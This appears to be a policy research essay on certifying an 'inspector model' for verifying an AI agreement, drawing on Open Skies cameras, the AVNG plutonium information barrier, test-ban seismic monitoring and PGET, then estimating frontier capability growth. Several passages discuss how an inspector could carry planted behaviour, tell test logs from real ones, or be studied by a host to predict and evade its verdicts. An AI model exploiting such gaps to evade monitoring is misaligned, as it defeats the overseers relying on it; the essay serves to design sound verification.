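Spitzer says the winning argument in Washington was that 30 centimetres on a digital sensor is equivalent to 30 centimetres on film. The suspicious agencies still had a point, because the 30-centimetre limit decided whether the camera was legal but did not cover everything a host might worry about. The new camera recorded colour, and part of it recorded near-infrared light, which can reveal camouflage made from cut vegetation. Digital images are also easier to work with.

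### Objections in 2016 and 2018

In February 2016 Russia submitted data for the same type of camera on the Tu-154, a long-range aircraft that it could fly over the United States. Admiral Cecil Haney, who led US Strategic Command, told a House subcommittee that he worried about what such flights could reveal about American infrastructure. General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said he "would love to deny the Russians" this capability (Reif, 2018, *GOP Takes Aim at Surveillance Treaty*). According to Brookings, however, officials at the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff found that the sensors fell within the treaty's scope and that only the change from film to digital was new.

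These objections caused no obvious delay. Fifty foreign experts attended the preliminary event in April, and 64 experts from 22 states completed the certification in June, according to Russian Aviation's *Russia to use digital video cameras on surveillance flights* (2016). The certification came about four months after the submission, which roughly matches the 120 days that the State Department had mentioned. In December the US government relaxed its sanctions on a Russian entity so that contractors could buy and maintain OSDCAM4060. The purpose was to improve the US ability to verify Russia's compliance, according to the State Department's *Modification of Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act Measures* (2016).

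The Tu-214 finally came up for approval in September 2018, carrying the camera the members had already accepted on older aircraft. Experts from 23 states examined it from 2 to 11 September. According to *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018), 22 states signed the report, but the United States refused without giving a reason. A Russian official said the head of the American delegation had cited direct instructions from Washington.

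A week later, Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson told a Senate committee that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The same day, the United States told the other members that it would approve the aircraft, TASS reported. A State Department official told Defense News that the aircraft and its sensor met all the treaty's requirements (*US reverses course, certifies Russian Open Skies aircraft*, 2018). Spitzer dates the American signature to 26 September, but a Pentagon spokesman quoted by Russian Aviation confirmed it on the 24th, the day it happened.

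The refusal therefore lasted thirteen days. Woolf says it delayed the flights planned for 2018, but no flights had taken place that year before September either. Spitzer attributes the earlier lack of flights to a separate dispute, in which Georgia refused to accept Russian flights.

### The American camera

US officials had argued for digital cameras since 2005, but the US camera was never certified. In March 2012, a presidential directive required the Defense Department to budget for one. The government asked for bids in September 2015 and awarded a contract in February 2016 for work that was supposed to take three years. In late April 2020, the new camera was still in testing on one of the two American aircraft, and the Air Force was aiming for certification in the 2022 fiscal year, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet* (2020). President Trump announced on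 21 May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect that November.

Spitzer blames the slow start on bureaucracy and competing priorities, and the later problems on the complexity of the design. No foreign veto caused the delay. The design was complex because the government had based its ground coverage requirements on those of the old film cameras, which led the contractor to combine several digital cameras and stitch their images together. Romania decided in 2018 to buy a simpler set of commercial cameras, and a small German company had installed them by the spring of 2019. A successor to an inspector model could run into the same trouble if the parties insist that it match the old one in every respect.

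### Technical time and political time

The dates allow a rough division between the time that experts needed and the time that governments added.

| Period | What happened | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to May 2010 | Experts test cameras and write the rules | About 4 years | Technical, with some political reservations |
| May 2010 to September 2013 | Russia prepares a camera; the Cyprus dispute paralyses the commission for about 18 months | 3 years 4 months | Mixed |
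| 21 to 27 September 2013 | Experts examine the first digital camera | 7 days | Technical |
| 27 September 2013 to 2 June 2014 | The United States delays its signature | 8 months | Political |
| February to June 2016 | Members approve the camera on the Tu-154 | About 4 months | Technical |
| 2 to 11 September 2018 | Experts examine the Tu-214 | 10 days | Technical |
| 11 to 24 September 2018 | The United States refuses, then signs | 13 days | Political |
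| March 2012 to April 2020 | The United States orders and tests its own camera | About 8 years | Budgets and engineering |

The process took about eight years from the start of the talks to the first flight. Politics clearly accounted for eight months of that. Counting the whole Cyprus dispute raises the time attributed to politics to about 26 months, or roughly a quarter of the total, though some of the Russian reservations before 2010 may have been political too.

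Politics accounts for a much larger share of the certification lag, which starts only when the design is fixed. The date when Russian engineers fixed their camera's design is not public. If they submitted their documents about four months before the end of the 2013 event, as they did before the 2016 approval, about thirteen months passed between submission and the first flight. The United States spent eight of those months deciding whether to sign.

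The estimates for an inspector model look somewhat optimistic compared with this record. The high estimate is six months for settling disputed findings and seven years from first talks to service, and the camera took longer on both. The middle estimate for the certification lag is 18 months, only five months longer than the camera's, although a model is far harder to test. But the Open Skies members were in no hurry, and two governments that feared an imminent danger could presumably move faster. The 2016 approval also took only four months, which suggests that approval speeds up once the rules exist and the experts have seen the equipment before.

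### Where an inspector model would differ

A third member's dispute could not hold up an agreement between the United States and China alone. But either government could still bring in an unrelated dispute of its own, as the House committee tried to do over Ukraine. A government that refused to sign would also face less pressure to give way. In 2018 the United States stood alone against 22 other states, many of them its allies, and announced its reversal after a week. In a two-party agreement, the pressure would come only from its rival, unless the two had agreed beforehand on a rule against vetoing renewals.

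In both 2013 and 2018, American objections delayed the signature after the examination was over, even though US experts had several earlier chances to raise concerns. The wait did not harm the camera, but it would leave an inspector model further behind the systems it had to examine. If frontier capability doubled every six months, an eight-month wait for a signature would add 1.3 doublings to the capability gap, a factor of about 2.5.

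The members could also wait because their old tool still worked. Between August 2002 and the end of 2010, they carried out 739 flights with film cameras, some of which used technology from the 1970s. A tank was no harder to photograph in 2010 than in 1992. The main threat to the old cameras was the shrinking supply of film, since by 2010 Kodak had discontinued two of the three types it made for these flights. If the parties to an AI agreement took eight years to approve a second inspector, the first would probably become useless for judging new models long before then, though it might still add up chip-hours.

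The precedent helps least with testing. Experts can measure a camera's resolution from images of a row of bars, and a camera that is too powerful can pass if it is flown higher. No single measurement would show that an inspector model is accurate, leaks nothing and has no planted behaviour. In 2018, an official who wanted to delay a camera had few grounds for objecting once the experts had checked its resolution. An official who wanted to delay an inspector model could always cite a genuine technical doubt, so allowing eight months for a late objection may not be enough.

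Even for cameras, one agreed test went out of date before any state used it. The treaty's members spent about two years revising the rules for certifying infrared sensors and adopted the revised rules at the end of 2007, but by 2015 no state had certified such a sensor. When Germany fitted a thermal camera to its new aircraft in 2019, the old rules for line scanners were no longer in force, and the commission had to agree on a procedure for current technology before anyone could certify the camera.

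## How long jointly trusted nuclear measuring equipment took

The AVNG, a plutonium-measuring system that a Russian weapons laboratory built with American money, is the closest thing in arms control to an inspector that gives only a verdict. It uses red and green lights to show the answers to three questions about a sealed container and hides everything else. Russia and the United States demonstrated it in June 2009, eleven and a half years after their experts began work, but no treaty has used it.

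### Three questions behind an information barrier

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material around the world, began the Trilateral Initiative to find out how the agency could monitor plutonium released from the two countries' weapons programmes. Some of the plutonium was still in classified forms, and the agency's usual detectors would have revealed secrets to its inspectors. Revealing them would also have raised a legal problem, as Mayhew points out in *Verification Is Possible*, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others obtain such weapons, even indirectly.

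The experts' answer was an information barrier, a combination of shielding, software and procedures that surrounds ordinary detectors and lets out only the agreed result. In the AVNG (attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays), the detectors and computers stand in a shielded room about 3.7 metres long, with the operator's panel outside. An attribute is a yes-or-no property that the parties have agreed to check, usually by comparing a secret measurement with a public threshold.

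*AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes three attributes, each shown by a light. The first light is green if the container holds plutonium. The second is green if the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which separates weapons-grade plutonium from most plutonium made in power reactors. The third is green if there are more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, so a container with 2.1 kilograms and one with 4 kilograms would produce the same light. A germanium detector identifies plutonium by its gamma rays and measures the ratio. A second detector counts neutrons, and the system uses the count to work out the mass.

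MacArthur, Langner and colleagues concede in *The Attribute Measurement Technique* that the lights protect the host well but give the monitor little reason to trust them. The designers therefore gave the AVNG two modes. In secure mode, used for classified items, the monitor sees only the lights. In open mode, an external screen also shows the detailed measurements and calculated values, so the monitor can compare them with what is known about the item.

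The operator cannot choose the mode. The system enters open mode only if its optical sensors find two grooves cut into the containers that hold unclassified test material. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* notes that ordinary wear could not produce such grooves. The AVNG has no permanent memory for measurements, and it clears its working memory after each session or whenever something unexpected happens.

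A correct result in open mode is useful only if the instrument behaves the same way in secure mode. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* how the designers ensured this. One computer controls the system and has the information about which kind of container is inside. It cannot send any information to the second computer, which does the measuring, so the second computer cannot treat a test differently from a real inspection. An inspector model would need the same protection, but that would be harder to provide because the model has to read the logs and might recognise invented ones from their contents.

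### From the first meetings to Sarov

A technical team from the two countries and the IAEA started work in December 1997. After four years of meetings, the team had only provisionally agreed on the requirements and had not set the mass threshold (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, 2001). On 30 November 2001, once they had all the necessary permissions, the parties signed a contract in Vienna to develop, test, certify and demonstrate the system.

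The Trilateral Initiative ended the following year. The American and Russian governments declared that it had fulfilled its mandate as a feasibility study and announced further talks with the IAEA, but these never took place. The weapons laboratories continued the work without the agency. The Russian institute VNIIEF built the system in the closed city of Sarov, with US government funding and help from the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories.

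By June 2005 VNIIEF had made most of the mechanical parts and was waiting for Los Alamos to export the measuring equipment before it could finish the installation and start testing (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, *Progress of the AVNG System*, 2005). The Russian institutes then had to make and analyse plutonium sources for the tests, and they dated the certified values between August 2007 and January 2008. VNIIEF assembled the complete system in 2009.

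The demonstration in June lasted three days. The AVNG was in a secure area that the American observers could not enter, so they sat in a conference room and watched each morning's work on video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and later looked for it in the video. They also telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera.

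The operators made seven measurements of test items, six of plutonium and one of an imitation source that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights showed the correct result every time. Only the last measurement was in secure mode, after the operators had filled in a groove so that the container would pass for a classified one. They then opened a door, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the AVNG shut down as designed.

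The demonstration used fairly easy cases. The sources in Kondratov and colleagues' list of its measurements were all about a kilogram or more away from the mass limit. The Russian institutes had made four plutonium sources, and one was just above both limits, with a mass of 2.006 kilograms and a ratio of 0.107, but it is not on the list. VNIIEF had tested the system beforehand and may have used that source then, but the observers did not see the AVNG tested on a close case.

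### What took the time

In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, Luke (2010), a participant from the Livermore laboratory, thought the project had taken "much too long" and that high staff turnover had caused some of the delays. Luke adds in a footnote that the technical experts were not entirely to blame, since such projects depend on budgets and policy makers. Communication was good by the standards of the two weapons complexes. In the early years the experts met twice a year and held monthly conference calls, but Luke still thought they should have talked more.

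Razinkov and colleagues count making the test sources among the most complicated tasks, and the parties arranged a separate contract for it. Inspectors normally check a detector with samples from the stock they are inspecting, but here the stock was secret. Livke, Hauck and colleagues describe in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG* how the Mayak plant dissolved eight spent fuel assemblies from two types of reactor to obtain three plutonium mixtures. A second institute analysed ten samples of each mixture, and a third calculated the certified values and their errors. The precise analysis took the most labour.

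The invented logs for testing an inspector model would be much cheaper than plutonium, but it would be harder to show that they resemble real logs. Langner and colleagues raised the same concern about the sources, which might differ a good deal from the classified items.

Ordinary engineering problems caused trouble as well. VNIIEF's first control electronics had more than a hundred signal lines and proved unreliable, so the engineers replaced them with commercial modules, as Razinkov, Livke and colleagues explain in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG*. In two earlier American prototypes, some faults occurred in secure mode but not in open mode. The engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because the information barrier hid the diagnostic data from them too. Langner and colleagues suggested letting the host see error codes on a separate display. If an inspector model failed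 only on real logs, its engineers would have the same problem and would probably need a similar arrangement.

These accounts don't give the number of years each cause added, but the American prototypes allow a rough comparison. US experts built the first alone and showed it at Los Alamos in June 1999, eighteen months after the technical talks began. The following summer they demonstrated a second, which measured six attributes, including the three that the AVNG later used. The basic technology therefore existed about nine years before the demonstration at Sarov.

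Much of the difference probably came from working together. The Americans could use their own laboratories and materials, whereas the joint project needed permissions, exports and a contract between two weapons complexes. But VNIIEF's design also differed from the American one. According to *AVNG*, an annotated bibliography of the project (Smith and MacArthur 2019), the Russian system relied more on software to control access to information and put the equipment in a shielded room instead of shielded boxes. The American prototypes were also only demonstrators, with faults that would have been unacceptable in the field.

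### Demonstration was not certification

The AVNG got further with host certification than with authentication. Thron and colleagues write that the Russian side had certified that the instrument would not release classified information. They are more cautious about the monitor's side, saying that authentication will generally not produce absolute confidence. The American observers knew the design well and could choose some of the tests, but they saw the instrument only on a screen.

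The project was also only partly a joint development. According to MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, it explored some of the issues, but in a true joint development both sides would have built identical copies from an agreed design. They add that either party can veto a design, which gives the monitor's doubts as much weight as the host's.

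The experts had originally designed the system for the IAEA, which would still have to authenticate it. According to Mayhew, the three parties were far from settling this when the Trilateral Initiative ended. If the agency supplied the equipment, the host could examine it by secret methods, reject it without giving a reason and refuse to return it. The parties had agreed in principle to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together, and to keep authenticating it while it was in use, but never did so.

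Mayhew thinks that the remaining problems could have been solved with more time, but that political support ran out first. Calling the initiative a feasibility study had made it easier to fund but also easier to abandon. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, quote a less optimistic scholar, Nancy Gallagher, who argues that without political guidance, technical experts either avoid the central disputes or propose solutions that policy makers do not support. The AVNG partly fits this description, since its builders could show that the lights worked but could not decide who needed to trust them.

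The AVNG reached a stage roughly equivalent to the trial inspection of an inspector model. It did not have the final signatures, and there was no agreement to sign.

### Two decades of rehearsal for the test-ban treaty

By contrast, the technical work of the Group of Scientific Experts was well advanced by the time the politicians were ready. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the group in 1976 to work out how countries could pool data from their earthquake stations to detect underground nuclear explosions. The group designed a system and tried it out before the conference began negotiating a full test ban in 1994.

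The participating countries ran three large tests. In 1984 they mainly exchanged short lists of readings, such as when a seismic wave arrived and how strong it was. In 1991 they exchanged the recordings themselves on a large scale. In the third test, from January 1995, stations sent data continuously to a prototype international centre near Washington. The seismic monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which states signed in September 1996, drew heavily on this work. The treaty has not come into force, but its stations are operating and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

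Approval took only part of the twenty years between the first meeting and the treaty, since for most of that period nobody was trying to approve anything. The experts had not committed to a final version, so they could redesign the system between tests as computers and communications improved. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly rehearse on trial models before the freeze date.

### How the IAEA approves its own instruments

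The IAEA has a standing procedure for new equipment, described in its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). The agency defines what it needs and coordinates development programmes in its member states. It then tests the resulting equipment for reliability, ease of transport and, above all, suitability for inspectors working in nuclear facilities. It authorises equipment and software for routine use under a quality assurance procedure.

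The process has been slow even with a procedure in place. The conference paper *Developing equipment for safeguards use by the IAEA* drew on a US support programme in the early 1980s and found that much of the new equipment had taken "a surprisingly long time" to reach routine use. The most helpful steps were completing field tests with all the interested parties and providing technical support while the agency was buying the equipment.

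A more recent example is the Passive Gamma Emission Tomography instrument, or PGET. Inspectors lower this ring-shaped device into a cooling pond, and in about five minutes it produces a cross-section of a spent fuel assembly that should reveal a missing fuel rod. The IAEA and some of its members had worked on the technique since the 1980s. Work on the prototype began in 2004, and it went through four test campaigns between 2009 and 2014 (Bélanger-Champagne, Peura and colleagues, *Effect of Gamma-Ray Energy on Image Quality in Passive Gamma Emission Tomography*).

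By October 2014, *A Prototype for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2014) had reported that PGET could detect a single missing or substituted rod in two types of fuel assembly, and that its developers planned to finish the project that year. But in 2015 and 2016 a German company replaced the detectors, electronics and software. The team tested the new version at power plants in Sweden and Finland in early 2017, and the IAEA approved it that December. Tim White, an IAEA expert, said that developing PGET had taken "decades of effort".

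Of these cases, the last part of this history comes closest to a certification lag. If the new hardware was complete sometime in 2016, the IAEA took between one and two years to approve it, a range that includes the middle estimate of 18 months for an inspector model. PGET was easier to approve, though, because inspectors can look at its image, so it needs no information barrier, and because the agency was approving a tool for its own staff. On the other hand, nobody was treating the approval as an emergency.

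### The cases compared

| Case | Start | Approval or demonstration | Years | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US prototype | December 1997: technical talks begin | June 1999: demonstration | 1.5 | Little delay; one country built it at home |
| Second US prototype | June 1999: first prototype shown | Summer 2000: demonstration | About 1 | Little delay; one country built it at home |
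| AVNG | December 1997: technical talks begin | June 2009: demonstration | 11.5 | Joint working: permissions, exports, test sources, staff turnover and budgets |
| Test-ban seismic monitoring | 1976: expert group founded | September 1996: states sign the treaty | 20 | No full negotiations until 1994 |
| PGET | 2004: work on the prototype begins | December 2017: IAEA approval | 13 to 14 | Long field tests and a rebuild |

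Slow cases may be over-represented, because makers have little to write about when everybody accepts their instrument within months. The two American prototypes are the quickest cases here, but no monitor had to rely on them. The fastest real approval, either in this record or under Open Skies, took four months. It was for the Russian camera in 2016, a type that the members had already accepted. None of these cases shows rivals quickly accepting a new instrument whose raw data the monitor cannot see.

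The high estimate for an inspector model is seven years from first talks to service. The AVNG took eleven and a half years from first talks to a demonstration, and about seven and a half from the signing of the contract. It had lost its intended user in 2002, before the demonstration.

Nearly all of that time passed before the equivalent of a freeze date. The AVNG was not complete until 2009, so at most six months passed between its assembly and the demonstration. The nuclear cases therefore cast more doubt on the estimates for the preparatory work than on those for the certification lag. A delay in the preparatory work does less harm, as long as the parties have not yet frozen a model.

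### Why the instruments survived the wait

Plutonium gives off the same gamma rays today as it did in 1997. A detector that could identify it when the talks began could still do so at Sarov, and a threshold the experts agreed on in one decade meant the same thing in the next. The long delay wasted money and lost the project its political support, but it did not make the measurement less accurate.

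The materials change over time in ways that physicists can calculate. Livke and colleagues give the test sources a shelf life of ten years, during which users have to correct the certified values for radioactive decay. In one source, plutonium-241 made up about 5.7% of the plutonium. Its half-life is roughly 14.3 years, so after ten years the share would be 5.7% × 2^(−10/14.3), or about 3.5%. The two isotopes that determine the second light decay far more slowly. Over the same ten years, plutonium-240 falls by about 0.1% and plutonium-239 by about 0.03%, so their ratio hardly changes.

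Trust in the equipment's computers does not last as long as the physics behind its detectors. Mayhew notes that the Trilateral Initiative took place well before cyberattacks became a prominent threat to national security. A modern version would need protection against malicious code like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. The AVNG's detectors might still work well, but its authentication would have to start again to account for new kinds of attack.

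A host can also look for better ways to cheat. *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Emission and Attenuation in Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2019) considers the possibility that someone replaces rods in a fuel assembly with fresh fuel or other radioactive material. Researchers have kept working on the image analysis since PGET's approval, partly for this reason. But any substitute obeys the same physical laws as the original rod, which limits what a cheat can make it look like.

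An inspector model would have this protection only for the simplest parts of its work, such as adding up chip-hours. For the rest, the parties would have no known rate of change, like a half-life, from which to calculate a correction.

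## How fast a fixed inspector falls behind the frontier

The closest equivalent to a half-life for an inspector model is the doubling time of frontier capability, D, which researchers can only estimate from a few years of tests. A reasonable estimate in late 2026 is about four months. At that rate, a model that was at the frontier on its freeze date would be four and a half doublings behind by the time it completed 18 months of certification and could start inspecting.

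### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure of frontier growth is the time horizon, which METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents then attempt each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person would need. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the agent usually finishes several times faster.

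In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) since 2019 and 130.8 days (4.3 months) since 2023. An older, smaller set of tasks had given 165.3 days since 2023, so changing the tasks shortened that estimate by about a fifth. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 November and used tasks that take people far longer. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

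A simple check gives a similar answer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at about five hours. If a working week is 40 hours, growth from five hours to a working week is three doublings in roughly a year, or one every four months.

The figures for the newest models are the least certain. Cotra, who works at METR, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. It spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress, so comparing two successive models cannot show whether D has changed.

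Relying on the long-run trend is risky too. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best models would have a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, which was already above that trend. By March the forecast seemed much too low, and by November the best models had reached a working week. Two governments that planned a certification around the 6.5-month figure could easily underestimate progress in the same way.

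Some doublings of a model's time horizon are larger steps in capability than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, each doubling of task length added roughly equal difficulty. Counting doublings therefore makes more sense for current models, with horizons of hours or days, than it did for models with horizons of a few minutes.

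### Scores across many benchmarks

A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, or standard tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a scale can compare two models that have never taken the same test, by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

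The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without reasoning had risen by only 6 points a year. The index has no natural zero, so it can't show that one model is "twice as capable" as another. The time horizon doubled about 2.8 times a year over a similar period, so by a crude conversion, one doubling corresponds to roughly 5 points.

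Epoch's list of leading models shows what an 18-month certification lag would have meant. OpenAI's o1 took the lead on 17 December 2024 with 142.7 points. If two governments had frozen an inspector of equal ability that day and deployed it in mid-June 2026, it would have entered service 20 points, or about four doublings, behind the frontier. Eleven more models had taken the lead by then, the last of them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 162.5 points. Even GPT-5.4 Nano, a small and cheap model from March 2026, scored higher than o1.

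An inspector frozen in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead with 155.1 points, would still be in certification a year later. By November 2026 the top two models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

New models also appear often. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A certification lag of 18 months is about eleven times that long. Frequent releases don't prove that progress is faster, though, because a company can release the same improvement in one large step or four small ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this when fitting its trends.

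### Has the frontier sped up again?

The four-month estimate is too long if progress has accelerated in the past year, and there is some evidence that it has. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, they estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

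dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, puts the recent trend in the same data at 29 points a year. At 5 points per doubling, that would mean a doubling time of about two months. But dprkay also found that the data fit a different account quite well, in which Anthropic's large Mythos models brought a single jump and the trend afterwards was 1.63 times as steep as before.

The industry as a whole seems to have sped up less. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, the frontier sped up only once, and Anthropic later caught up by adopting a method OpenAI already used.

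Public scores up to August 2026 support the more cautious view. The leading score on Epoch AI's index rose 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, and no model had passed Fable 5 by mid-August. But these scores don't include that autumn's releases. If Anthropic now sets the frontier and keeps its recent pace, D could fall to about two months.

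### Why training compute is a poor guide

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, no longer tracks capability closely, although it would be a convenient measure for an agreement because inspectors can count chips and hours. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

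backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. A reply in the same thread points out that it covers most of the year's Claude models but not necessarily the largest, which may have used more.

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computing. The computing needed for a given capability therefore halves every 4.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 6), close to the doubling time of the time horizon. The rate probably differs with the size of the training run, because many improvements help large runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

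This growth affects even an inspector that only adds up chip-hours. Its sums would stay correct, but the cap it enforces would restrict developers less and less. After 18 months of sixfold annual gains, a developer could stay under a fixed cap and still train a model that would have needed about 15 times as much computing at the start of that period.

Developers could instead use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any training by trial and error. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes it as a shared measure for AI developers and gives figures for OpenAI's models. Using those figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

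However, loss leaves out later training, which has become a major source of new abilities. Kaplan gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their values. The recent fall in OpenAI's loss is another reason to plan for a short D, but it doesn't give a value for D.

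### How far behind an inspector starts

On its freeze date, an open-weight inspector already trails the best closed models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so Epoch AI's scores for Chinese models give a rough idea of the gap.

Kimi K3, the highest-scoring Chinese model in the data, reached 157.3 points in July 2026, a little over four months after OpenAI passed that level with GPT-5.4 Pro. This lag was nearly seven months for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but only about one month for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Kimi K3's score is uncertain by about two months of progress in either direction. An open-weight inspector frozen in late 2026 would probably start four to seven months behind the best released models, or between one and two doublings if the doubling time D is four months.

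The true gap would be wider because developers have unreleased models. Cotra and Denain show one such OpenAI model in their chart, and METR's assessment included some unreleased Anthropic models. If the best unreleased model were three months ahead of the best released one, the gap would grow by three quarters of a doubling. A constant head start would not change D. But if developers began withholding their best models for longer, public releases would understate the rate of progress, and any D based on them would be too long.

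### Acceptance tests wear out

An inspector's score on its acceptance test stays the same as long as its weights do, but over time the score becomes a worse guide to its performance on new records. The test can also become useless for judging the inspector's successor.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that AI companies used to compare coding models, is a recent example. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page about it (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

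MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, became obsolete more gradually. Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 43.9% when researchers published the exam in 2020, and that GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Scores then levelled off just above 90%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. Companies have since stopped reporting their MMLU results.

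The same could happen to an inspector's tests. Once every candidate scores close to the maximum, the test can't show which is best. Errors in the answer key matter even sooner. If several in a hundred of the honest cases are mislabeled, the parties can't establish that an inspector accuses fewer than one in a hundred honest hosts. Even secret cases can go out of date, because a developer may adopt a new way of training that produces logs unlike any in the test.

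Tests of AI ability can wear out much faster than an inspector can be certified. METR published its larger set of tasks on 29 January 2026. Its record of updates shows that by 8 May it had added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The tasks had lasted just over three months at the top of their range, about half as long as even the low estimate of six months for the certification lag. The tests for an inspector would probably last longer, because the parties would only need to know whether a candidate was good enough, not exactly how good. Even so, a test that the parties agreed on two years before the freeze could need replacing before anyone used it.

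### Becoming familiar to the host

A fixed model also ages because the host can study its weights from the freeze date, or earlier if the original is an open-weight model. Over time, the host's experts learn where the inspector tends to make mistakes and get better at predicting its verdicts. Their progress depends mainly on how long the host has had the model and how hard it has tried to understand it. No published measurement gives a rate for this kind of ageing, so building an allowance for it into D would be misleading. The parties would do better to set a separate limit on how long any one version may stay in use, and to count the certification lag towards that limit.

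### Which measure fits an inspector's work

The time horizon is the best measure here. METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the skills needed to work out from logs and code what a data centre had been doing. The results are also given in doublings, and a planner can picture a task that takes a person a day more easily than a score of 150. The ECI is better as a check because it covers more kinds of work and depends less on a few very long tasks. Algorithmic efficiency is the right measure for deciding when to revise a limit on compute, but it is a poor guide to how well an inspector can read a log.

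The time horizon applies to only part of an inspector's work. METR does not count searching 10 million words for particular items as a long task, because many people or copies of a model could divide the search. An old inspector could therefore still search very large logs for known signs of a violation. It would be more likely to fail at piecing together a forbidden training run from many small jobs that each looked harmless, since each discovery would affect what it had to look for next.

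An inspector also needs to be right far more often than half the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, but it expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar. The doubling time may therefore be similar for an inspector, even though its horizon would be much shorter.

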